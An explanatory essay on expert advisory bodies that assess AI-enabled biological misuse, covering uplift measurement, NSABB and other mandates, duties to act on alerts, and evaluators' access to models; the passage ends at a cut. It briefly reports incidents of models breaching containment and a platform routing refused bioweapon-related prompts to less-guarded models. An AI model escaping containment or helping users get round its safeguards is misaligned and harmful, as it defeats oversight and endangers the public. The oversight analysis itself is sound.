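# Advisory bodies on AI-enabled biological misuse: mandates, alerts and duties to act

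## What an alert is and what it can oblige a government to do

Governments and international organisations appoint advisory bodies of experts to judge whether new technology could help someone cause biological harm on purpose, and much of that work now concerns artificial intelligence. An advisory body assesses a question and advises an authority, which keeps the power to decide. The weakness of this arrangement is that experts may see a danger before officials do but cannot order a company to withdraw an AI model. The officials who can may not be convinced, or may not think the matter is their responsibility. Legal systems differ considerably in what they require of officials in that situation, and some require nothing.

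In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when he learned that H5N1 bird influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once, and Panjabi told him to wait. Panjabi's team had agreed beforehand to escalate if the virus showed sustained transmission between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases. He finds no such agreement for AI. When Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that AI had crossed a threshold in its capacity to support a biological attack, Panjabi accepted the claim and observed that nothing followed, because nobody had decided in advance what crossing it should trigger.

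The comparison makes the method look a little better than it is. Doctors can observe and count infections that pass from person to person, but it is far harder to observe how much an AI model would help a person do harm, partly because two rather different kinds of system are involved.

### Two kinds of AI system

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. The large language models behind chatbots, for example, can answer questions, summarise papers, write code and help users troubleshoot. A biological AI tool is a model built for biological data. Some of these tools, such as the genome model Evo 2, write new stretches of DNA, while others, such as AlphaFold, predict the shapes of proteins. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research institute RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra says that chatbots produce text and biological tools produce sequences, which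 is nearly right but doesn't describe AlphaFold, the tool she mentions.

General-purpose models and biological tools could contribute to misuse in different ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 50 experts, several of whom thought that general-purpose models let more people attempt sensitive work. Others worried more about biological tools, which may extend what an already skilled group can design. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, drew a similar distinction in October 2026. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he spoke first of unsophisticated actors who gain capability, and then of "a second and different risk", that AI could generate pathogens nobody has seen before.

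Neither kind of system makes anything physical by itself. Panjabi points out that a person still needs synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that no published study has yet shown AI designing a novel human pathogen from start to finish with laboratory confirmation, although researchers have used genome models to produce working viruses that infect bacteria. The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to separate. The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), signed by several dozen scientists and policy specialists, singles out AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks on their own and are beginning to connect to laboratory equipment. A general-purpose model that can operate a biological tool for a user belongs to both categories, and a body whose remit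 covers only one may miss the combination.

A warning about a leading general-purpose model can usually go to one large, identifiable developer, whereas biological tools are scattered across many countries. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 of these tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 advanced tools examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Once people have downloaded a tool, no company can disable their copies, and a regulator who receives an alert about it may have nobody to instruct.

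### Uplift, and why it is hard to measure

Specialists use the word uplift for how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. Much of biology is already public, so a chatbot that accurately repeats a textbook adds little for someone who could have opened the textbook. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a model against public tools alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One group of volunteers works on a scenario with the model, another has only ordinary internet search, and specialists grade the results without knowing which group produced which. The difference in grades is the estimate of uplift.

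To measure that difference, researchers must first decide who the user is, what the user could have found anyway, which kinds of misuse count, how to score the work, and how large a difference matters. Each choice can change the result. For biology, Gupta and colleagues admitted volunteers who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. Complete beginners might have benefited more or less from the same model.

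Leading organisations use "uplift" to mean different things, according to a comparison in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). RAND counts any gain in human performance that comes from access to AI. The British government's AI safety institute applies the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it similarly but does not define a method. OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, has meant the change in performance from one version of a model to the next. An adviser who reads about uplift in two company documents may therefore be reading about different quantities.

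Even with an agreed definition, the experiment would be hard to run. Members of the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, which shrinks the difference the study is meant to measure. The developer may update the model halfway through. Performance on short, artificial tasks may be a poor guide to performance on long projects, and researchers cannot tell a real effect from luck in a small study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was realistic but had too few data for a statistically significant result. Biology also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill of hand and eye that people acquire by practice and rarely write down, so an answer that looks excellent on paper may fail in the laboratory. Results can also reach policymakers late. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable noted that research shaping policy in 2025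 had appeared in 2024 and had tested models from 2022.

No single number can measure how much an AI model helps with biological misuse, because the effect depends on the user and the task. Chan and colleagues argue that a lone individual mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can pool its skills to turn the same information into practical capacity. A state programme may gain little relative to its existing capability, yet even a modest improvement there could matter more. They warn against comparing results directly across studies that range from written tests to laboratory work, and they read the evidence so far as showing more help with digital tasks than with physical ones. An advisory body will therefore seldom be able to call a model dangerous without qualification. Its findings will cover only some users and some tasks, and the model tested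 may already have a successor.

### Who advises, who measures and who decides

Four kinds of institution, including advisory bodies, handle such evidence, and the European Union has an example of most of them. The European Commission describes the scientific panel under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, as an "expert advisory body". Its 60 members advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

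The AI Office is a regulator, so it can compel companies to act. It gained the power to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must set a deadline and state that the company risks a fine for an incorrect or incomplete answer.

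The scientific panel has already influenced the AI Office's work without needing a formal alert. In November 2026 the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported that the panel had contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. The panel provided the expertise to frame the questions, and the Office had the authority to require answers.

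An evaluator tests a model and reports what it did. The job requires technical skill and independence from the developer, so the AI Office held a workshop on both. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers that workshop. Evaluators may be outside firms or public employees; before joining RAND, Guerra worked at NIST, the federal standards agency, where she built up the American government's capacity to test models for national security weaknesses. A test result can show that a model answers certain questions well, but it is not the evaluator's job to decide whether society should accept that.

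Finally, an intelligence service has information about what particular people are trying to do. McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, which no panel of biologists could have discovered from test scores. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. However, an intelligence service can rarely show outsiders the grounds for its judgement.

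### Warnings, reports, recommendations and alerts

Like the institutions themselves, the documents they produce vary widely. A warning is any statement of risk, whoever makes it. McCallum's speech and the AIxBio Global Forum's statement were both warnings. The statement's signatories, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a former prime minister of New Zealand, called on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to act together. Because they addressed so many groups, no particular recipient has to respond.

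A report sets out evidence and analysis. In August, RAND (2026) published a report that maps how an AI-enabled attack could unfold and proposes nine safeguards, reasoning that a lone individual and a state programme call for different defences. In a recommendation, an advisory body asks an authority to adopt a course of action. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies makes recommendations to the Commission, and the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* explains that it may do so on request or on its own initiative. A recommendation can cover a subject as broad as the governance of AI in general.

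An alert is a formal notice of a specific risk, sent by a body under a power in its mandate. It therefore has a definite sender and addressee, and usually some rules about its contents. The power to send an alert does not by itself create a duty to act on it. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, which provides for the EU's qualified alert, the Commission "may exercise" its investigative powers once the panel has sent one.

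### From mandate to follow-up

Between the first suspicion and any change in the world a warning passes through six steps, and it can fail at each of them.

An alert begins with a mandate, the legal or administrative text that defines what an advisory body covers, what powers it has, who sits on it, whom it advises and how long it lasts. A committee on dangerous pathogens, for example, may have no authority to look at software. The body also needs access to information. Developers often see misuse first because it happens on their own systems; Panjabi notes that Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models and banned the accounts. Experts who cannot see such records or a company's own test results have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

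The body must use the information to reach a finding, a judgement that its members are willing to put their names to, and state how sure they are. Panjabi's decision in 2023 rested on a negative finding, a reminder that a good procedure also stops false alarms. The body must then choose whom to tell and how much to reveal. Details that would convince an official might also instruct an attacker, which specialists call an information hazard. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable suggested making general findings public and sharing sensitive details with only a select few.

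The recipient then either responds or does not. The last step is follow-up, in which someone checks whether the promised response happened and whether it worked. Lawmakers can easily leave this step out of a law because attention has often shifted to other problems by then.

Some of these failures are much easier to notice than others. Journalists can ask why a minister ignored a published alert. But if a panel never obtains the data that would have alarmed it, it issues no alert, and to outsiders it looks as though there was nothing to warn about.

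### The ladder of obligation

What the recipient must do at the response step can range from nothing to changing policy. The possible duties fall into five levels, from weakest to strongest. All the examples are invented.

| Rung | What the recipient must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nothing | A panel writes to a minister about a new AI model, and the minister may put the letter in a drawer. |
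| Acknowledge | Confirm receipt | The ministry must confirm within five days that it has the letter and name the official in charge of it. |
| Reply with reasons by a deadline | State a position and justify it | The minister must tell the panel within 60 days whether she accepts its finding, and why. |
| Investigate | Look into the matter | The regulator must open an inquiry within 30 days and obtain the developer's test results. |
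| Take measures unless a stated exception applies | Act, or show that the exception holds | The regulator must suspend access to the model unless the developer proves that it has removed the fault. |

An acknowledgement records when an alert was received and by whom, so the official cannot later claim that it never arrived. A duty to respond usually requires a reasoned reply, which leaves the decision with the government but puts the reasons for it on record, where a parliament or a court can examine them. A duty to investigate goes further because it requires the government to act. It suits the kind of evidence that uplift studies produce, because the government often has powers that the experts lack and can use them to find out whether a plausible suspicion is true.

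Some laws use a formula called "act or explain", under which an official must follow a recommendation or justify not doing so. She may give any reason she is prepared to defend. This duty ranks just below the strongest kind, under which she must act unless she can show that an exception written into the law applies. A duty to investigate ranks above a duty to send a reasoned reply, but it may achieve less if it has no time limit and the reply is due within a month. Any duty is weak if nobody can enforce it.

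Not every alert should carry the strongest duty to act. BioWatch, the American programme that monitors city air for biological agents, often raised alarms over harmless, naturally occurring microbes, and the Federation of American Scientists records that these false positives undermined trust in the system. A rule that forced officials to act on every signal would have made each error more harmful. The RAND report, however, warns that some safeguards take years to build, so a government that waits until the risk is undeniable will not have them in time. A strong duty may also make advisers more cautious. A panel whose alert automatically took a product off the market would want to be very sure before sending one, and would probably send it later.

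## How advisory bodies get their mandates

The text that sets up an expert panel mostly determines whether the panel can send an alert and whether an official must respond. Two American boards are useful examples because the government publishes their charters in full. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises on the oversight of biomedical research, including research that someone could misuse. The National Biodefense Science Board advises on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. Both report to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Their charters share much of their wording, but the clauses that differ give members quite different opportunities to raise a concern about AI.

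### Legal basis

The health department announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004, after a National Academies committee had proposed a board of this kind, and the members first met in June 2005. At first the board rested on the secretary's general power to appoint advisers rather than on a law of its own, according to the *NSABB Charter* from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the research agency that manages the board. A secretary could end a board set up this way at will.

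Congress strengthened the board's position in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, the secretary "shall establish" the board. The section names eight departments and offices that must send non-voting representatives and lists the expertise the secretary should look for in voting members. It sets no minimum number of voting members and no meeting schedule. The National Biodefense Science Board has had a statutory mandate since Congress created it in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006.

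Both boards must also follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers most groups of outsiders who advise federal agencies. The Association of American Universities briefing *National Science Board Dismissals Call Attention to Broader Issue of Federal Scientific* lists the main duties as open meetings with few exceptions, public notice, access to records, and a membership that balances different points of view. Each committee also needs a charter that defines its task. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, the agency must file copies of the charter with Congress, the Library of Congress and the General Services Administration, which oversees committees across the government. Under the U.S. Code, a committee may do nothing except prepare its charter until the charter has been filed.

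### Subject

Congress defined the subject of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) as the oversight of biomedical research, and the board has always focused on laboratories. In 2012 NSABB described its tasks as advising on the reliability of people with access to dangerous agents, on training for scientists and laboratory workers, and on policies for publishing sensitive results.

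Under ASPR's *National Biodefense Science Board Charter*, the Biodefense Board advises on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents, "whether naturally occurring, accidental, or deliberate", and on what advances in biotechnology mean for those threats. (ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the part of the health department that supports the board.) The question of whether a chatbot could help a terrorist obtain a pathogen is clearly within this charter, because the board's mandate is defined by the threat, whether it began in a laboratory or in software. To take up the same question, an NSABB member would first have to show that it concerned the oversight of biomedical research.

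### Who sets the question and calls the meeting

NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* describes the board as taking up issues "at the request of the United States Government". Under the statute, the board advises on training for high-containment laboratories and the national need for such laboratories when the secretary asks. Congress attached no such condition to advice on dual-use research, so the board can arguably offer that advice without a request.

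The charter makes this freedom hard to use. An NIH employee, the designated federal officer, approves or calls every meeting and approves every agenda. Members would need her agreement to discuss a newly released AI model as a board. The charter provides for roughly three meetings a year, as needed, but NIH lists only five since the start of 2018, the latest on 21 November 2024. The charter budgets a fifth of one employee's time for staff support.

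The Biodefense Board has a standing duty to advise on current and future trends, and it must meet in public at least twice a year. This gives its members regular chances to raise issues they have not been asked about, and 1.6 full-time staff help them prepare. But extra meetings require a request from the secretary or the assistant secretary who runs ASPR, so a member who learned something alarming the week after a scheduled meeting could not call one herself.

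### Who appoints and removes members

The health secretary appoints the voting members of both boards. NSABB may have up to 25, who serve overlapping terms of up to four years and can stay on until a successor arrives. On 1 September 2026 NIH listed five members: a university research director, a safety manager at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, a biomedical engineer, a specialist in hospital preparedness and an emeritus immunologist. Because a quorum is a majority of the members actually appointed, three of these five could adopt a recommendation in the name of the whole board. The charter sets no minimum membership, so it allows a secretary to shrink the board to almost no members.

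Congress gave the secretary less choice over who sits on the Biodefense Board. Four of its 13 voting members must represent the drug, biotechnology and device industries, and four must represent academia. Another four seats must go to a practising health professional, someone from an organisation of health care consumers, an expert in paediatrics and a public health official from outside the federal government. The secretary can choose anyone for the last seat. ASPR invited applications for the unpaid, three-year posts from 22 October to 22 November 2026. No seat requires expertise in AI, though an AI expert could apply for one of the academic or industry seats.

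Neither charter gives grounds for removing a member. American courts usually take such silence to mean that the official who appoints may also dismiss.

### To whom the body reports

NSABB advises the health secretary, the director of NIH and other agencies with an interest in the subject. The Biodefense Board advises the secretary or the assistant secretary, and the health department must also give every recommendation, finding or report to the relevant committees of Congress. Those committees can hold a hearing and ask what the secretary did about the advice, but the secretary has no duty to reply to the board.

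When a committee that advises the president submits a public report, the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* requires the president or a delegate to report to Congress within a year with either proposals for action or "reasons for inaction". NSABB and the Biodefense Board advise the health secretary, so their reports do not trigger this duty. An advisory body can therefore lose the right to a reasoned answer merely because its mandate directs its advice to an official below the president.

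The rules for smaller groups within a board also matter, because specialists often do the detailed work there. On both boards, a working group must take its conclusions to the full membership. The Biodefense Board's members must then debate and approve them in a public meeting before anything goes to the department. This process is sensible for a report on vaccine supplies but awkward for a warning about a particular weakness in an AI model, because the details may be an information hazard and even a week's delay matters.

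Some legislators would prefer a body that makes decisions itself instead of advising others. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, bills introduced in both chambers in March 2025 would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research.

### When the mandate expires

NIH's *NSABB Charter 2016* (2016), like the later charter, describes the board's duration as "continuing" but says the board terminates after two years unless someone renews it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act sets this limit and allows an official to renew a committee any number of times, for up to two years each time. If a committee exists at an agency's discretion, the head of the agency must also approve a written explanation of why it serves the public interest. NIH's *Office of the Director, Notice of Charter Renewal* (2026) is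 an example, for a board that advises on international health research. The U.S. Code exempts a board created by Congress from automatic termination if another law fixes the board's duration.

Because charters expire regularly, officials must consider whether a committee is still useful, but a committee can also stop working without anyone deciding to end it. The health department filed NSABB's last published charter on 7 April 2024, and its two-year term ended in April 2026. In September, NIH still displayed that charter and no successor. The department may have renewed the charter without updating the page. If it did not, the board can take no official action, although the law still requires the secretary to have one. The Biodefense Board does have a current charter, which Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. signed on 14 August 2026.

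### Other ways to build an advisory body

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in the defence authorisation act for 2022. Congressional leaders and the senior members of the armed services committees chose the commissioners, several of whom were serving legislators. The commission studies biotechnology and national security, including the use of AI in biology, and published its main report in April 2025. Commissioners who sit in Congress can introduce their recommendations as bills, which no member of NSABB can do. The commission is temporary, which suits its purpose of producing a strategy better than it would suit monitoring new AI models as they appear.

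The World Health Organization (WHO) has a technical advisory group on the responsible use of the life sciences and dual-use research. WHO staff convene the group and select its members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The group can consider AI as part of the life sciences. But it advises WHO, which cannot make a country restrict an AI model, so national governments would still decide even if the group and WHO agreed completely.

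The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The panel covers AI in general, which clearly includes language models. Its main task is to write an annual report that synthesises existing research and is relevant to policy without prescribing it. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses, which plainly include a terrorist's misuse of a chatbot but may not include a state's weapons programme. An annual summary of published research is also poorly suited to reporting a company's recent, unreleased test results.

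Britain relies more on government policy than on legislation. Its 2023 Biological Security Strategy promised a lead minister and a Biosecurity Leadership Council that brings officials together with industry and academia. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for biological and other risks, is part of the science department and has no founding statute. In an emergency, the government can convene scientists as the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. Ministers can change these arrangements quickly as the technology changes, but a unit whose findings they dislike has no protection from such changes. Under the government's principles of scientific advice, ministers are expected to explain publicly any decision that goes against such advice, which the American charters do not require. This expectation is political, and scientists cannot enforce it in court.

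The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has no mandate from any government. Former senior American officials founded it in 2014, and private donors fund it. It chooses its own subjects and timing and needs nobody to renew its charter, but it has no right to official information or to a reply from the government. Its influence can be considerable, though it depends on reputation and contacts. Its first major report, in 2015, called for a national biodefence strategy, and the following year Congress ordered the executive branch to write one.

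| Body | Legal basis | Remit over AI models | Power to start its own inquiry | Power to issue an alert | Duty on the addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB | Statute since 2022, with a two-year charter | Through a request from the government, within biomedical research | Doubtful; an NIH official controls meetings and agendas | None | None |
| National Biodefense Science Board | Statute since 2006, with a two-year charter | Not named, but covers deliberate biological threats | Yes, on trends in biotechnology | None | None; Congress receives copies |
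| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | Statute, temporary | Yes, where AI affects biotechnology and security | Yes, within its subject | None | None to adopt its recommendations |
| WHO technical advisory group | Decision of WHO | Yes, as part of the life sciences | Limited; it serves WHO's programme of work | None | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly resolution | Yes, for non-military uses | Partly; it assesses existing research each year | None | None |
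| UK arrangements | Government policy | Yes, through the AI Security Institute | Yes for the institute, within government priorities | None | No legal duty; an expectation that ministers explain |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | None; a private body | Whatever its members choose | Yes | None | None |

All of these bodies can issue warnings, but unlike the EU's scientific panel, none has a formal power to send an alert. Their mandates were written with considered policy advice in mind, and with little thought for a sudden discovery about one product. The seniority of the experts and the level of the institution have little to do with the gap.

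### Whether a statute protects a body

People who design advisory bodies often want a statute because a minister cannot repeal one. Decent evidence supports this preference. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*, counted 273 advisory committees at the health department at the start of 2025 and found that the department ended 75 of them that year. One was NIH's committee on emerging biotechnologies, which began in 1975 as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and was a public forum for the kind of safety questions that AI now raises in biology. The department gave cost as its reason. Abrams works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group strongly critical of the administration, but he took much of his information from the government's database.

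The Food and Drug Administration recommended terminating its committee on how to communicate risk, but Congress had created the committee and only Congress could end it. The statute could not make anyone use the committee, however, and the government's database now lists it as "administratively inactive".

A statute does not guarantee that members will keep their seats, either. Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to guide the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research. It gave board members staggered six-year terms so that no president would normally replace them all at the same time. AP's *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026) reports that all 22 members received an email in April 2026 ending their appointments immediately. They had planned to meet the following week and were finishing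 a report on the state of American science.

According to NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026), the White House justified the dismissals by citing a 2021 Supreme Court case which, in its view, cast doubt on whether people without Senate confirmation could exercise the board's powers. Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, replied that if the case applied, dismissing the members did not solve the problem. The White House's argument depends on the board having powers such as approving major funding awards, which NSABB lacks. Members of a purely advisory board would therefore be harder to dismiss on that ground, but they would also have fewer protections, since NSABB's charter provides for terms of *up to* four years.

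NSABB is the clearest example of neglect. Its statute was intact, but only a fifth of its seats were filled and no meeting had been listed for nearly two years. The Biodefense Board has a similar statute and was recruiting that autumn. Congress fixed the size of the Biodefense Board and reserved most of its seats, which may make vacancies more embarrassing. But two boards are too few to tell whether this made the difference or officials found one of them more useful. Firmer wording does not guarantee compliance. Abrams notes that the federal committee on autism met once in 2025, although its charter required two meetings. To protect a body against neglect, Congress would probably have to let somebody outside the department enforce such terms, or let the members call a meeting themselves.

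### Whether laboratory mandates cover AI

NSABB was designed for laboratory research, but its latest assignment includes AI models. Following a new federal policy on dual-use research in 2024, the government asked the board for strategies to deal with risks from biological design tools, from datasets and from research done entirely on computers. NIH's description of the task includes tests of whether AI models can assist with dual-use biology, safeguards on access to deployed models, and checks on who is using them, known as "know your customer" practices. Congress did not have to amend the statute for the board to take on this work. NIH lists no report from it. The later account of the American record covers what became of the board's advice on other subjects.

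The assignment is limited, however, to models and data "in life sciences settings", which fits a university's genome model better than a general-purpose chatbot that a company built with its own money and sells to the public. Because some biologists use the chatbot, the board could interpret its assignment broadly enough to include it, but the company could reasonably object. The board also depended on the government to ask for advice on AI. If no official had thought of AI in 2024, the members would have had to persuade the NIH officer to let them take it up.

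Membership may be a bigger obstacle than wording. NSABB's charter suggests more than twenty additional fields of expertise, from plant health to export controls, but not computing. The secretary may add other fields but does not have to. The Commerce Department has no guaranteed seat among the non-voting members, although it contains NIST, whose guidance on AI misuse the board was supposed to build on. A board of biologists can judge whether a model's answer about a virus is correct, but it would struggle to judge whether the developer's safeguards would stop a determined user. The AI specialists on the UN panel may struggle to judge the biology.

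Drafters can avoid most disputes over scope by defining a body's subject as the harm it should help prevent, as Congress largely did for the Biodefense Board. The secretary could then ask the body about a pathogen, a laboratory method or a language model under the same clause, but would still have to appoint someone who understands language models.

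## What the experts are allowed to see

Even an advisory body with suitable members and a broad mandate depends on what others show it. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test those models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access without the filters and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, and the company did not notice. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk as very low. Experts who read the company's entire file that month would have found no reason to send an alert.

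After Anthropic discovered the gap, it used one of its models to search every message people had sent in the period. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In August the company changed its February rating to low and admitted that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist. The gap probably did no harm, but an alert can be no better than the information behind it, and in this case even the developer lacked that information.

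### Who holds the evidence

Anyone can read published research, but it can trail the newest models by years. Developers have more recent evidence from testing their models before release, but the summaries they usually publish may leave out what an adviser most needs. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could not replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon. That judgement depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Because there were so few, an adviser would want to read their notes and find out where they disagreed.

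Experts can also question a model directly, but the public version is of limited use. If it refuses to answer, they learn something about its safeguards but very little about what a person could get from it if those safeguards failed. To measure that, they need a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, and only the developer can supply one for a closed model.

Records of what people do with a model are even harder to obtain. Anthropic identified about 35 separate research efforts that might be cause for concern in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The company predicted that AI providers would keep gaining a view of real-world threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". The claim is plausible, though Anthropic has an interest in being seen as indispensable.

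Companies that make DNA to order know who ordered which sequence. Many screen orders for dangerous organisms and check their customers, but each company sees only its own orders, and customers expect their research plans to stay private. Intelligence services such as MI5 may know what a suspect intends without knowing whether the biology would work.

Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes one of the five misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked the request. The company later linked the work to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. The request had come through an intermediary platform that passed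 prompts Claude rejected to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Anthropic's records would show its own refusal but not what another model answered. An advisory body would also need the second developer's logs, any relevant DNA orders and whatever an intelligence service knew about the institute, and no single organisation holds all of that.

### Access by agreement

In the United States and Britain, government testers see unreleased models because developers let them. The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.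 By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use information that they could not take to a company's office. The centre aims for "voluntary product improvements". If it found that a model gave a novice serious help with a pathogen, it could tell the developer and the rest of the government, but the agreements as announced give it no power to delay the release.

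Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. NIST's announcement names no advisory body as a recipient of the results, and it includes no process for sharing them with NSABB or the National Biodefense Science Board. The outside experts appointed to advise on biology would therefore see the best test results only if an official decided to brief them.

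Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on agreements with developers and has no legal power to demand access to a model. Its findings can reach ministers without passing through a committee. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, including for biological capabilities, and published accounts of the work. The institute shares other findings privately with the developer, and no standing rule requires it to send those findings to an independent panel of biologists. In the European Union, by contrast, the scientific panel can ask for information through the AI Office.

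Under a newer proposal, outside evaluators would work inside the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working alongside the developer's staff might hear of a strange result on the day it appeared, and could ask for records left out of reports or ask whether the filters covered contractors. But the arrangement's value to a government will depend on whether evaluators can choose what to examine and on whom they may tell, because an evaluator who had agreed to keep everything confidential could not warn anyone outside the company.

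When access is voluntary, companies may hand over a model sooner, and with less involvement from lawyers, if they trust the tester and do not fear a penalty. But the company can end that access whenever it wants, and may be most inclined to do so when the results are bad. In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) itself proposed that governments require developers of the most capable models to engage external evaluators and to disclose results, risks and incidents.

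### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk report

A private review came closest to providing the access an advisory body would want. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological capabilities and checks whether their safeguards work, has assessed several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2026 it reviewed the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February risk report. Its reviewers read the text without the redactions in the public version, saw the non-public data on which the company had based its risk determination, and could ask follow-up questions. They could therefore judge the evidence itself, rather than only Anthropic's summary of it, and publish their conclusions about the risk.

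The February report did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Reviewers can test the reasoning in a file and ask what is missing from it, but they will struggle to find a fault that the company has not found. An inspector who could examine the systems would have had a better chance of finding one.

SecureBio had no veto over the report or the models. Its influence depended on whether Anthropic, its employees or the public found the review persuasive. METR, another independent evaluator, also used non-public material to review the section on the risk that AI might automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR (2026) published an updated review with an appendix that set out the differences between the two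 versions. The reviewers could improve the report's argument but could not stop Anthropic from using the model it described.

The current terms for such reviews are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk. The current version took effect on 8 July. A reviewer receives the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights, and the company asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must keep confidential material secret but may otherwise criticise the report or the company's conduct. No one involved in the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there.

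Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if the public report omits important information and covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines by the model's ability to automate AI research. The ability to help a team design a new biological weapon would not by itself meet that definition. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report and send it to the board, and the outside reviewer may receive it up to a week later. The company says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board considers the report.

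Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that helps to oversee the company, can also demand a review. Anthropic gave the trust this power on 29 April, along with the right to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The trust had not demanded a review of the August report, which disclosed the contractor gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praised the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, but thought the trust should ask for a review next time. When Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1, it let outsiders examine a near-final version for other dangers but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones.

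Anthropic arranged one unusual check on the August report. It gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and criticised the decision to redact one incident completely, on the grounds that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. The policy does not promise outside reviewers similar access. If a company can let a model search its files for omissions, it could presumably let a few human experts do the same under supervision, though they would need more time.

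### What developers must report by law

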